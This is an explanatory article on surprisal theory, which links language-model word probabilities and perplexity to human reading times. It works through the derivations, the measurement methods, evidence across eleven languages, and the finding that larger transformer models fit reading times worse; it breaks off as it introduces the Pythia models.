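# Surprisal theory and whether low language-model perplexity predicts human reading ease

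## Surprisal, perplexity and how reading effort is measured

According to surprisal theory, people read some words more slowly than others because a word takes more effort to process the less predictable it is from the text before it. Psycholinguists have worked with this idea since 2001, and they now get most of their predictability figures from language models. Engineers use the same figures to evaluate the models. They measure a text's perplexity, which is calculated from the average of these figures and is low when the model predicted the text well. If predictable words are easy to read, a text with low perplexity should be easy to read too. That inference conflates several claims, and separating them requires some definitions.

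### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon used a similar prediction task to estimate how much information English carries. He had people guess a hidden text letter by letter and corrected them when they were wrong. Developers train a large language model in much the same way, having it predict billions of words and adjusting it after each guess.

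The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding text)

When the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so "all" in the example has 1.2 bits and "that" has 3.6. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so the surprisal of the sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

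Most current models work in tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that psycholinguists still use widely, splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", whereas the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus, splits it into "do" and "n't" (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2026, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*). To get a whole word's surprisal, experimenters usually add the surprisals of its tokens.

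Perplexity condenses the surprisals of a text into one number. For a text of n words with surprisals s₁ to sₙ,

perplexity = 2 to the power of (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

One can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. In their chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin imagine a language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word the same probability has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue".

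The same chapter gives the probabilities for a sentence short enough to work through by hand. They come from a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the word before it. The model was built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an early dialogue system about restaurants in Berkeley.

| Word | Probability after the previous word | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 2.00 |
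| want | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| english | 0.0011 | 9.83 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| (end of sentence) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The surprisals add up to about 15.0 bits. Dividing by five gives a mean of 3.0, and 2 to the power of 3.0 is a perplexity of 8.0. The word "english" contributes two thirds of the total, which the average doesn't show. If "chinese" replaces "english", its probability after "want" is 0.0065, the probability of "food" after it is 0.52, and the perplexity of the sentence falls to 5.6. The perplexity is lower because the people who used the system asked for Chinese food more often than for English food, so it would be odd to conclude that one sentence is written more plainly than the other.

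Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities for three models trained on the same 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested on the same text. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. A single model's perplexity also changes with how much preceding text it is given. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish, the multilingual model mGPT had a mean surprisal of 4.64 bits per word with the full preceding context and 7.48 bits with only three words of it, which correspond to perplexities of about 25 and 179. Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same token vocabulary, and a model trained on the test text will have a perplexity that is too low.

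### Where surprisal theory comes from

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) introduced the proposal that reading effort tracks surprisal. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and Hale's used a grammar whose rules had probabilities taken from a corpus. In one sample of newspaper text, for instance, a simple noun phrase such as "the horse" was about seven times as common as one containing a clause, such as "the horse raced past the barn" when it means "the horse that somebody raced past the barn".

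Hale assumed that people apply the rules of grammar directly, that frequency affects how they do so, and that they are "eager", meaning that they use every piece of information as soon as they have it. After each word, the parser adds up the probabilities of all analyses that fit the words so far. The next word eliminates some of these analyses, which reduces the sum. Hale treated this elimination as the reader's work and measured it by the logarithm of a ratio, the sum before the word divided by the sum after it. That ratio is one over the word's probability in its context, so its logarithm is the word's surprisal. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", the word "fell" eliminates every analysis in which the horse does the racing, so surprisal and predicted reading time both jump there.

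*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007; later work cites the 2008 journal version) derives why effort should follow the logarithm of probability rather than some other function of it. In this account, a reader has beliefs at every point in a sentence about how the whole sentence will turn out. Each new word changes those beliefs, and the effort is the size of the change. Levy measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

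1. Let T stand for a complete structure, that is, an entire sentence together with its analysis. Before the new word w, the reader gives each T a probability, before(T).
2. The word w rules out every structure that does not have w in that position. The structures that remain had a combined probability of P(w), which is just the probability that the next word would be w.
3. The remaining structures keep their proportions to one another, but their probabilities have to add up to 1 again. The reader therefore divides each of them by P(w), so that after(T) = before(T) / P(w).
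4. The KL divergence from the old beliefs to the new is the sum, over the remaining structures, of after(T) × log₂ [after(T) / before(T)].
5. By step 3 the fraction inside the logarithm equals 1 / P(w) for every one of them, so the logarithm moves outside the sum. What is left inside is the sum of after(T), which is 1. The divergence is therefore log₂ [1 / P(w)], or −log₂ P(w), the surprisal of w.

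Suppose a reader is considering four ways a sentence could continue, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the next word fits only the last two. Their combined probability was 0.3, so each grows by a factor of 3.33, to 0.67 and 0.33. The base-2 logarithm of 3.33 is 1.74, which is also the surprisal, in bits, of a word with a probability of 0.3.

The algebra is exact, but it rests on assumptions about readers, some of them strong. The first is that a larger change of belief takes proportionally more work. One of Levy's reviewers objected that overwriting a number with a very different one is no harder than overwriting it with a similar one. Levy replied that the brain plausibly represents these probabilities as levels of activation, and that larger physical changes would use more resources. This conjecture is reasonable, and the step from bits to effort depends entirely on it. The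 derivation also requires a reader who considers every possible analysis at once. For a reader who tracks only a few, the equality holds approximately at best, although Levy noted that in typical sentences a handful of analyses account for most of the probability. A third assumption is that only the new word changes the reader's beliefs at that moment. If the wider context shifts as well, the fraction in step 5 may no longer be constant. Finally, since every structure contains its own words, a new word either fits a structure or rules it out, so the derivation does not cover a reader who misreads the word or is unsure what it was.

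The derivation has two consequences that matter for later research. First, doubling a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should save the reader as much effort as doubling it from 0.5 to 1, a prediction that reading experiments have since tested. Second, grammar, meaning and world knowledge affect effort only through the probability they jointly give to the next word, a constraint Levy called a "causal bottleneck". Two quite different models of language therefore make identical predictions about difficulty if they assign the same probabilities. The only free parameter is the amount of difficulty per bit.

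Levy's bottleneck argument lets experimenters replace Hale's grammar with a neural network that nobody designed as a theory of the mind. The probabilities in the theory are the reader's own, which nobody can observe, so the network's probabilities stand in for them. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that researchers now treat the networks as interchangeable, although different networks compute their probabilities in very different ways. By Levy's argument, these differences don't matter as long as the probabilities agree. In practice they seldom agree exactly, so choosing a model also means choosing a hypothesis about what readers expect.

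### Timing readers

Self-paced reading is the cheaper of the two main methods. The participant presses a key to reveal each word, and the time between two presses counts as the reading time for the word on the screen. In the usual version, each press also hides the previous word, so the reader cannot skip ahead or look back.

Eye tracking leaves the reader free to do both. In *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025), participants read newspaper articles on a monitor, one paragraph at a time, while a camera recorded the position of one eye a thousand times a second. Each paragraph appeared when the participant looked at a target where the text would begin. Participants read at their own speed and pressed a button when they had finished. They then answered a multiple-choice question on a separate page and could not return to the text.

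A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps, and the pauses between jumps, each a fraction of a second long, are called fixations. Suppose someone reading "The soup was seasoned with coriander and lime" fixates on "coriander" for 210 milliseconds, then on the end of the same word for another 90. The reader then jumps back to "seasoned" for 180 milliseconds (a regression, unrelated to the statistical technique), returns to "coriander" for 120 and moves on to "and". Leaving aside the time the jumps take, this gives four different reading times for "coriander". The first fixation lasts 210 milliseconds. First-pass time, which many papers call gaze duration, runs from first entering the word to first leaving it and comes to 300. Total fixation time includes the later visit and comes to 420. Go-past time runs from first entering the word until the eyes move on to its right, so it also includes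 the second look at "seasoned" and comes to 600. Researchers generally take the early measures to reflect recognizing the word and the later ones to reflect fitting it into the sentence and the wider text, an interpretation that *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) sets out.

Readers also skip words, and studies handle skips differently. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) counts a skipped word as a reading time of zero. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026), a study of Chinese, excludes skipped words, reading times above two seconds and the first word of each paragraph. If six readers in ten look at a word for 200 milliseconds and four skip it, its average reading time is 120 milliseconds when skips count as zero and 200 when they are excluded. If readers skip predictable words more often, excluding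 skips removes part of the effect that surprisal is supposed to explain. Many studies therefore report the skip rate and the rate of regressions alongside reading times.

### Separating surprisal from length and frequency

Predictable words tend to be short and common, and each of these properties speeds up reading on its own. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) compares two endings for "The soup was seasoned with". In that context, "salt" has a surprisal of 2.96 bits under mGPT and "coriander" 8.58. But "coriander" is also more than twice as long and rarer overall. In a standard frequency database, its surprisal based on frequency alone is 20.10 bits, against 14.62 for "salt". A reader who slows down at "coriander" could be responding to any of these differences.

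Researchers separate them with a regression, an equation that predicts each reading time from several properties at once:

reading time = a + b × length + c × word frequency + d × surprisal + error

A program chooses the values of a to d that bring the predicted times closest to the measured ones. The coefficient d is the number of extra milliseconds per bit of surprisal among words of similar length and frequency. The effect of surprisal can be separated from those of length and frequency because the same word appears in different contexts. "Salt" is expected after "The soup was seasoned with" and unexpected after "She filled the bathtub with", but its length and frequency stay the same. Contrasts like this over thousands of words allow a precise estimate of d. Most studies also include the length, frequency and surprisal of the previous one or two words, because slow reading often spills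 over from one word to the next.

How well a regression separates the effects of surprisal and frequency depends on how frequency is estimated. Subtracting a word's surprisal in context from its frequency figure shows how much the context lowers its surprisal. With the database frequencies, the soup sentence lowers the surprisal of "salt" and "coriander" by almost the same amount, 11.66 and 11.52 bits. Hopton and colleagues also estimated frequencies from mGPT, by letting it generate text and working out how often each word would occur. With those estimates, the reductions are 16.67 bits for "salt" and 22.94 for "coriander". The choice of frequencies can therefore change whether an effect in a regression appears to come from surprisal or from frequency.

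To test whether surprisal improves predictions of reading time, researchers fit the equation with and without the surprisal term. Each version assigns a probability to every measured reading time, high if the prediction was close and low if it was far off. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood, and the gain is the log-likelihood with surprisal minus the log-likelihood without it. Suppose a reader spent 260 milliseconds on a word, the version without surprisal predicted 230, the version with it predicted 250, and typical errors are around 50 milliseconds. With the usual bell-shaped error curve, the gain for this word is (30² − 10²) / (2 × 50²) = 0.16, in natural logarithms, so the version with surprisal makes the observed time about 1.17 times as probable. The gain is negative for words whose reading times are predicted better without surprisal. Studies report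 the total or average gain, ideally over words not used to fit the equation, because an extra term always improves the fit to the data used to set its coefficient.

A gain in log-likelihood measures how well the pattern of surprisals matches the pattern of reading times, while d measures the size of the slowdown. The gain doesn't depend on the overall level of the surprisals. Adding two bits to every word's surprisal would quadruple the perplexity but leave the gain unchanged, because the constant a would absorb the shift.

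### Three questions about surprisal and reading

With these tools one can ask three things that are easy to mistake for one another.

1. Within one model, do people read the words with higher surprisal more slowly?
2. Across models, do the surprisals of a model with lower perplexity fit reading times better?
3. Across texts, is the one with lower perplexity under a given model easier to read?

Hale and Levy's surprisal theory concerns how much readers slow down on single words. To predict that better language models will fit reading times better, it needs the additional premise that the probabilities in readers' heads are those of the texts on which developers train the models. Cotterell (2026) makes this premise explicit in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*. Only if it holds does a closer match to the texts bring a closer match to the reader. Inverse scaling,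 the finding that the fit worsens again beyond a certain point, casts doubt on the premise. Cotterell also argues that the theory is empty without some such premise, because one can construct a language model that reproduces any table of reading difficulties by giving each word a probability that falls exponentially with its difficulty and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The argument is mathematically sound, but it has less force when researchers fix the language model before looking at the reading times, because its surprisals can then fail to predict them.

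An invented example shows how the answers differ. Two models assign surprisals to two four-word texts in which all the words are equally common.

| | Reading times (ms) | Surprisals, model A | Perplexity, A | Surprisals, model B | Perplexity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 200, 220, 240, 260 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 32 | 1, 5, 2, 4 | 8 |
| Text 2 | 230, 250, 270, 290 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 16 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 4 |

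In both texts and under both models, words with higher surprisal take longer to read on average. Model B predicts both texts far better than model A does, but its surprisals account for only about a fifth of the variation in reading times within each text, while model A's account for all of it, at 10 milliseconds per bit. Both models give text 2 the lower perplexity, although people take 30 milliseconds longer per word to read it. Text 2 might have longer words, for example, and comparing the two perplexities doesn't allow for word length as a regression would.

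Anyone who uses perplexity to judge how easy a text is to read, whether a news article or the reasoning an AI model writes before its answer, assumes that texts with lower perplexity are easier to read. Surprisal theory would not guarantee this even if it predicted reading times exactly. Suppose each word takes 180 milliseconds to read, plus 10 for each bit of surprisal. A 100-word text with a mean surprisal of 6 bits has a perplexity of 64 and takes 24 seconds to read. An editor then rewrites the same content as 150 words that are more predictable, with a mean surprisal of 4 bits. The perplexity drops to 16 and the average time per word drops from 240 milliseconds to 220, but the whole text now takes 33 seconds to read.

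## How much longer an unexpected word takes to read

The last example used 10 milliseconds per bit to keep the arithmetic easy, but most measurements of real reading give between 2 and 4. The same experiments also tested whether each additional bit adds the same amount of time, however surprising the word already is. Surprisal theory predicts that it does, and perplexity can stand in for average reading time only if that prediction is correct.

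### A straight line in bits

For decades psychologists measured predictability with the cloze task, in which people supply the next word of an unfinished sentence. More than 90% of them continue "The children went outside to" with "play", but hardly anyone continues "My brother came inside to" with the same word. The method is too coarse for most words. If a hundred people complete a sentence, words with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million will both usually score zero.

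Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, took their probabilities from a trigram model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it. They applied it to two sets of reading times. One was the Dundee corpus, which contains eye-tracking records of ten people reading 51,502 words of British newspaper text. The other came from 35 students, who each read about 3,900 words of American English by self-paced reading. The regression allowed the relationship between probability and reading time to take whatever shape fit best, while controlling for word length, word frequency and the properties of the preceding words.

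Reading time rose linearly with surprisal over a range of about 20 bits, from words that were almost certain to words with a chance of one in a million. Going from one in 100,000 to one in a million slowed readers by as much as going from one in ten to one in a hundred. Nine of the ten Dundee readers showed this pattern individually, and the tenth showed no effect of predictability. Eye-tracked readers slowed down on the surprising word and the one after it, whereas self-paced readers slowed down only from the following word onwards, for about three words. The total delay was nearly the same with both methods.

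Words with a probability below 0.01 cover two thirds of the measured 20-bit range of surprisal, and reading time rises as steeply there as anywhere else. A simple theory of prediction can't explain this. Suppose a reader guesses each word in advance, choosing words as often as they really occur in that context, and loses 50 milliseconds whenever the guess is wrong. The average delay would be 25 milliseconds for a word with a probability of 0.5, 45 for 0.1, 49.5 for 0.01 and 50 for one in a million. Below 0.01 the delay would barely change, because the reader would hardly ever have guessed any of those words.

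In Smith and Levy's own explanation, readers may do something like guessing, but on pieces smaller than words. A reader might process "candy" as "can" and then "dy", each with a probability that depends on what came before. The word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, and its reading time is the sum of their times. Because a logarithm turns products into sums, the more pieces there are, the closer the total time comes to a logarithmic function of the word's probability, almost regardless of how the time for a single piece depends on its probability. The table applies the guessing rule to equally probable pieces, with a penalty of one unit for each wrong guess.

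| Pieces per word | Average cost, word with probability 1 in 100 | Average cost, word with probability 1 in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 3.69 | 6.02 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 8.80 | 1.95 |

The rarer word carries exactly twice as many bits, and the ratio approaches 2. This derivation of the line is elegant, but nobody has observed readers working in such small steps. Smith and Levy estimate that some rules would need ten or more pieces per word.

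### More readers, models and languages

Results from a trigram model and 45 readers are limited evidence for a general law. For *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) assembled six English datasets with more than 2.2 million reading times.

| Dataset | Readers | Material | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 35 | Passages of 292 to 902 words | Self-paced reading |
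| Dundee | 10 | Newspaper articles | Eye tracking |
| GECO | 14 | A novel by Agatha Christie | Eye tracking |
| Natural Stories | 178 | Ten texts with extra rare words and constructions | Self-paced reading |
| Natural Stories Maze | 95 | The same ten texts | Choosing the real next word over a false one |
| Provo | 84 | 55 passages of 39 to 62 words | Eye tracking |

They took surprisals from five models: one that counts sequences of up to five words, a probabilistic grammar, and the neural networks GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3. For each model, they compared regressions in which reading time rose in proportion to a word's improbability, to its surprisal, or to its surprisal raised to a power between one half and two. They tested each regression on reading times not used to fit it. Overall, plain surprisal predicted reading times better than the other fixed shapes, and improbability did worst. A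 regression that could fit any curve did not predict significantly better than the one linear in surprisal.

Some results fit an upward-bending curve better than a straight line. For the self-paced Natural Stories data, and for GPT-J's surprisals across all the datasets, the best fit was surprisal to the power of 4/3, which bends only slightly. For GPT-3's surprisals, it was the square. Shain and colleagues give these two models less weight because GPT-2, though far smaller, fit the reading times better. They also suspect that some of the texts were in GPT-3's training data, which would have lowered its surprisals most for the most surprising words and so bent a straight line upwards. This explanation is plausible but untested. They acknowledge that curves close to the straight line fit almost equally well, so the data are much stronger evidence against the guessing curve than against a gentle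 bend.

The evidence so far comes from English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used eye-tracking records from 29 to 54 native speakers of each language, who read twelve encyclopedia-style articles that translators had matched for content. The languages came from five families and included Finnish, Hebrew, Korean, Russian and Turkish. Adding surprisal, estimated with mGPT, to word length and frequency improved predictions of first-pass reading time in all eleven languages. A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time predicted no better than a straight line in any language.

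Each bit of surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds to the reading time of the word itself, with the smallest increase in Hebrew, and up to 2 milliseconds to that of the next word. For comparison, Wilcox and colleagues quote 3.75 milliseconds per bit from Smith and Levy's English data. The results are closer than one might expect, because Smith and Levy used a trigram model, which generally produces higher surprisals than a neural network, so each bit should add less time. Wilcox and colleagues recorded a skipped word as zero milliseconds, so some of the increase they found may reflect readers skipping predictable words more often.

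Predictions of reading time improved slightly when the regression also included the average surprisal of all the words that could have come next. Readers may therefore partly set their pace before they see the word.

### What a lower perplexity saves

The straight line gives a direct route from single words to whole texts. Let b be the cost in milliseconds per bit, and let a stand for everything else that affects the time on a word, including its length and frequency. If each word takes

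time = a + b × surprisal

then averaging over all the words of a text gives

mean time per word = a + b × mean surprisal = a + b × log₂(perplexity)

because perplexity is two raised to the mean surprisal. Halving the perplexity lowers its base-2 logarithm by exactly one, so it saves b milliseconds per word, whether the perplexity falls from 200 to 100 or from 20 to 10.

Halving a text's perplexity saves little reading time. Average first-pass time on a word is generally under 250 milliseconds, according to Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. If a word takes 250 milliseconds and b is 3.75 milliseconds per bit, halving the perplexity cuts the time by 1.5%, to 246.25 milliseconds. Over a thousand words, the reader saves just under four seconds out of more than four minutes. To save a tenth of the time, the perplexity would have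 to fall by a factor of about 100. Wilcox and colleagues' figures allow at most 6 milliseconds per bit, including the delay on the next word. At that rate, halving the perplexity saves 2.4% of the time, and saving a tenth requires reducing it by a factor of about 18.

The formula estimates the effect of surprisal with word length and frequency held constant, but an editor who replaces rare words with common ones usually changes all three. The changes in length and frequency may well affect the reader more than the change in surprisal. First-pass time also leaves out later rereading. Only tests on whole passages can therefore show how much faster people read the new version.

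Both perplexities must also come from the model used to estimate b. The strongest of the three Wall Street Journal models in the previous section gives the same text a mean surprisal 3.1 bits lower than the weakest does. At 3.75 milliseconds per bit, this would mean that people read the text almost 12 milliseconds per word faster, but changing the model does not change how fast people read.

The shape of the curve matters because perplexity depends only on the average surprisal, not on how it is distributed across words. A four-word text with surprisals of 5, 5, 5 and 5 bits has a perplexity of 32, and so does one with surprisals of 1, 1, 1 and 17. If reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, surprisal adds the same amount of time to both texts. Under the guessing rule, it would add about a third less time to the second text, because three of its words are easy to guess. If the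 added time grew with surprisal to the power of 4/3, the second text's one very surprising word would make its total 37% higher than the first's. Perplexity is therefore the right summary of a text's predictability only if the line is straight, or nearly so. Most sentences are less extreme than this example, so the slight curves that Shain and colleagues could not rule out would usually matter less.

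A straight line also means that the total slowdown from surprisal doesn't depend on how the text is divided into units. If "don't" carries 6 bits, it adds 6b to reading time, where b is the line's slope, whether it counts as one unit or as two with 2 and 4 bits. A curve would give two different totals. Because the choice of unit matters in other analyses, Kiegeland and colleagues propose that researchers first decide which linguistic unit they want to study and then convert the model's token probabilities to probabilities for that unit.

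### How much is word frequency

Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, measured how much surprisal and frequency overlap in the same eleven languages, again with mGPT. The two had a correlation of 0.57, so frequency alone accounts for about a third of the variation in surprisal. They argue that earlier work credited context with effects that are partly due to frequency.

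They start by noting that a regression can express the effect of context in two equivalent ways, through a word's surprisal in context or through the number of bits by which context lowers its surprisal. For "salt" in the soup sentence of the previous section, context lowered surprisal by 11.66 bits, from 14.62 to 2.96. Suppose a regression finds that each bit of frequency-based surprisal adds 2 milliseconds to reading time and each bit of surprisal in context adds 3. For "salt" this gives 2 × 14.62 + 3 × 2.96 = 38.1 milliseconds. Equivalently, each bit of frequency-based surprisal adds 5 milliseconds and each bit removed by context subtracts 3, since 5 × 14.62 − 3 × 11.66 is also 38.1. The two descriptions agree for every word and fit any data equally well, but the second makes frequency look two and a half times as important as the first does.

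Opedal and colleagues subtracted from each word's surprisal the part that frequency predicts, to get a measure of context that does not overlap with frequency. They then measured how much of the variation in first-pass times each property explained. The complete regressions explained 25 to 45% of it, excluding Korean, which behaved differently. Frequency explained the most, followed by word length, which explained roughly 7 to 12% after the same subtraction. Context explained only a small proportion. This method attributes the whole overlap to frequency, but when Opedal and colleagues attributed it to surprisal instead, frequency still explained more in most of the languages.

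These results mean that context explains less of the difference in reading time between words, but they don't reduce the extra reading time per bit of surprisal. As long as the regression includes frequency, subtracting frequency's share from surprisal changes the coefficient of frequency but not that of surprisal. Wilcox and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit already comes from regressions that include frequency. The context effect is therefore real, but it accounts for little of why one word takes longer to read than another.

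Results from varying the model's context also support a separate effect. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, the Spanish study from the previous section, the effect of surprisal on total fixation time was about a third smaller when mGPT had only the three preceding words than when it had twenty. A word's frequency is the same in both cases, so frequency cannot explain the difference.

A harder question for surprisal theory is whether a word's frequency has its own effect. "Cauldron" seems harder to read than "beer" after "She purchased a", but easier after "She stirred the boiling". Perhaps frequency matters only because common words are the best guess when the context gives few clues. If so, a measure of predictability that uses the whole context should make frequency redundant. Shain (2024), in *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*, tested this on the six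 English datasets with surprisals from GPT-2. Frequency and surprisal each improved the prediction of unseen reading times, and their effects were additive, with little sign that a helpful context weakened the effect of frequency. An earlier study by Shain found no separate frequency effect, but it used n-gram models with at most four words of context and a less flexible regression.

Goodkind and Bicknell (2021) found in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* that the probabilities of two-word and three-word sequences also affect reading times beyond the effect of surprisal. If a model's surprisals matched the reader's expectations, Levy's causal bottleneck would rule out all of these effects. Some theorists keep the bottleneck and assume that readers have imperfect access to the earlier context, which would make their expectations depend more on frequency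 and on the last word or two than a language model's do. Others treat retrieving a word from memory as a separate process that is quicker for common words.

On either account, a text made of common words will tend to have low perplexity and to read quickly. Much of that speed may be due to how common the words are, which a simple frequency count would also measure.

### What ordinary reading can establish

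None of the texts in these datasets was written to test surprisal. The results show a stable association across readers, languages and methods, but predictable words also differ from unpredictable ones in ways that no regression fully controls. They may be easier to combine with the meaning of the sentence so far. Smith and Levy acknowledge this possibility but ask why ease of combination should follow the logarithm of probability so exactly. Their point has some force, because a word's probability and its ease of combination can differ. An obvious statement, for instance, is easy to understand but improbable, because people rarely bother to make it.

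The model's probabilities also differ from the reader's. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-2's size with people's answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences. The highest correlation was 0.45, and agreement was weaker for improbable words, perhaps partly because too few people produced them. The straight line depends heavily on these words. Shain and colleagues could make a limited check on the Provo passages, which have cloze answers for every word. Regressions with surprisals computed from these answers still did best with a straight or nearly straight line, and GPT-2's surprisals predicted reading times at least as well as people's guesses did.

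It is also unclear what the slowdown reflects. Readers can partly make out the next word before their eyes reach it. In some experiments, the screen shows a different word or random letters in its place until the eyes arrive. Predictability then no longer affects first fixations or first-pass times, although it still affects later measures. The early effect might therefore come mostly from recognizing a half-seen word rather than from revising beliefs about the sentence. Shain and colleagues reply that the effect also appears in self-paced reading, which offers no such preview, and that false previews may teach readers to rely less on prediction.

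Experimenters can get closer to a causal answer by writing sentences that make a chosen word more or less predictable. Brothers and Kuperberg did this in a large self-paced reading study in 2021 and found that reading times followed raw cloze probability, as the guessing theory predicts. This was the strongest evidence against a logarithmic relationship. Shain and colleagues reanalyzed the data with GPT-2's probabilities, which capture differences among improbable words that cloze answers miss, and a logarithmic relationship fit better. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*, then tracked new readers' eye movements on the same sentences. First-fixation and first-pass times followed the logarithm of probability, most clearly with GPT-2's probabilities, and the odds of skipping a word appeared to as well.

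## Seventeen language models compared: larger ones fit reading times worse

Reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal from either a trigram model or GPT-2, but the two models don't predict it equally well. Until about 2020, experiments suggested that the model with the lower perplexity would predict reading times better. Experiments with larger models have since mostly found the reverse, at least beyond a certain amount of training.

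### When better models fit better

In 2018 language models were still much worse than people at guessing the next word, so their probabilities were unlikely to match readers' own. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, therefore tested whether the apparent effect of surprisal changes as models improve. They trained seven models on the same 0.8 billion words of news and used each to predict the first-pass times of the ten Dundee readers. Four were n-gram models, and the fifth was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word and keeps a running summary. The last two mixed the LSTM's probabilities with those of the 5-gram model.

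| Model | Perplexity on the Dundee texts | Gain in log-likelihood from surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 2-gram | 291 | 151 |
| 3-gram | 191 | 218 |
| 4-gram | 172 | 224 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| LSTM and 5-gram, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| LSTM and 5-gram, best weights | 73 | 284 |

Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in the gain. The LSTM departed most from this pattern, with a perplexity a third lower than the 5-gram model's but surprisals that fit hardly any better. Better models predicted more accurately which words slowed readers down, but the estimated slowdown per bit on the word itself did not depend on model quality and was the same for the 2-gram model and the best mixture.

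*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) extended the comparison to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and again the models with lower perplexity fit reading times better. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) pointed out that comparing perplexities requires models with the same vocabulary, which researchers cannot ensure when they use ready-made models. One way around this is to compare models within a family whose members differ mainly in size.

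### The main comparison

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) compared how well surprisal from seventeen transformers in three families fits reading times. In an earlier study with Christian Clark, they had found that the largest of four GPT-2 models fit reading times worst and the smallest best. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

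| Family | Models | Parameters | Training text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million to 1.6 billion | about 15 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 5 | 125 million to 20 billion | about 247 billion |
| OPT | 8 | 125 million to 66 billion | about 180 billion |

Oh and Schuler used self-paced reading times from 181 readers of Natural Stories and eye-tracking data from the ten Dundee readers. Their eye-tracking measure was go-past time, which includes time spent looking back at earlier words. They dropped the first and last words of sentences, along with self-paced times below 100 milliseconds or above three seconds, and set half of the remaining data aside for later tests. That left 384,905 self-paced and 98,115 eye-tracking observations.

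For each dataset, Oh and Schuler first fit a baseline equation that predicts the logarithm of reading time from the word's length and its position in the sentence. For eye tracking, the baseline also included how far the eyes had jumped to reach the word and whether the reader had looked at the word before it. The equation gave each reader their own coefficients and each distinct word its own constant. They then added the surprisals of one model at a time and recorded the gain in log-likelihood.

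In all three families and both datasets, the smallest model produced the largest gain, and the gain shrank with every step up in size. For each family and dataset, a line fitted to the gain against the logarithm of perplexity showed that lower perplexity went with a worse fit. Five of the six slopes were statistically significant at the 5% level. The exception was GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07), where the line was fitted to only four models. If the six tests were independent, five or more would be significant by chance about twice in a million attempts. The tests share two sets of readers, so they are not independent, and the true probability is higher.

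Two features of the design could have affected the result. First, Oh and Schuler calculated the gains on the same data they used to fit the equations, which inflates every gain. This should not favor small models, because all the equations for a dataset have the same number of terms. Second, the baseline lacked word frequency and the surprisal of preceding words. In the earlier study of four GPT-2 models, however, the ordering stayed the same when the analysis included frequency and when it allowed for delayed effects of earlier words.

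The trend holds within model families but not consistently across them. The two smallest OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of about the same size, yet they generally fit reading times better. Because the two families have very similar architectures, Oh and Schuler attribute the difference to the training text. OPT was trained on about twelve times as much text as GPT-2. GPT-Neo was trained on even more but fit reading times no better than OPT.

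### The turning point in training

These results seem to contradict those of Goodkind and Bicknell. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) used the Pythia family of models to find where the relationship reverses. Pythia's developers trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and saved copies at many points during training. Researchers can therefore vary model size and the amount of training separately.

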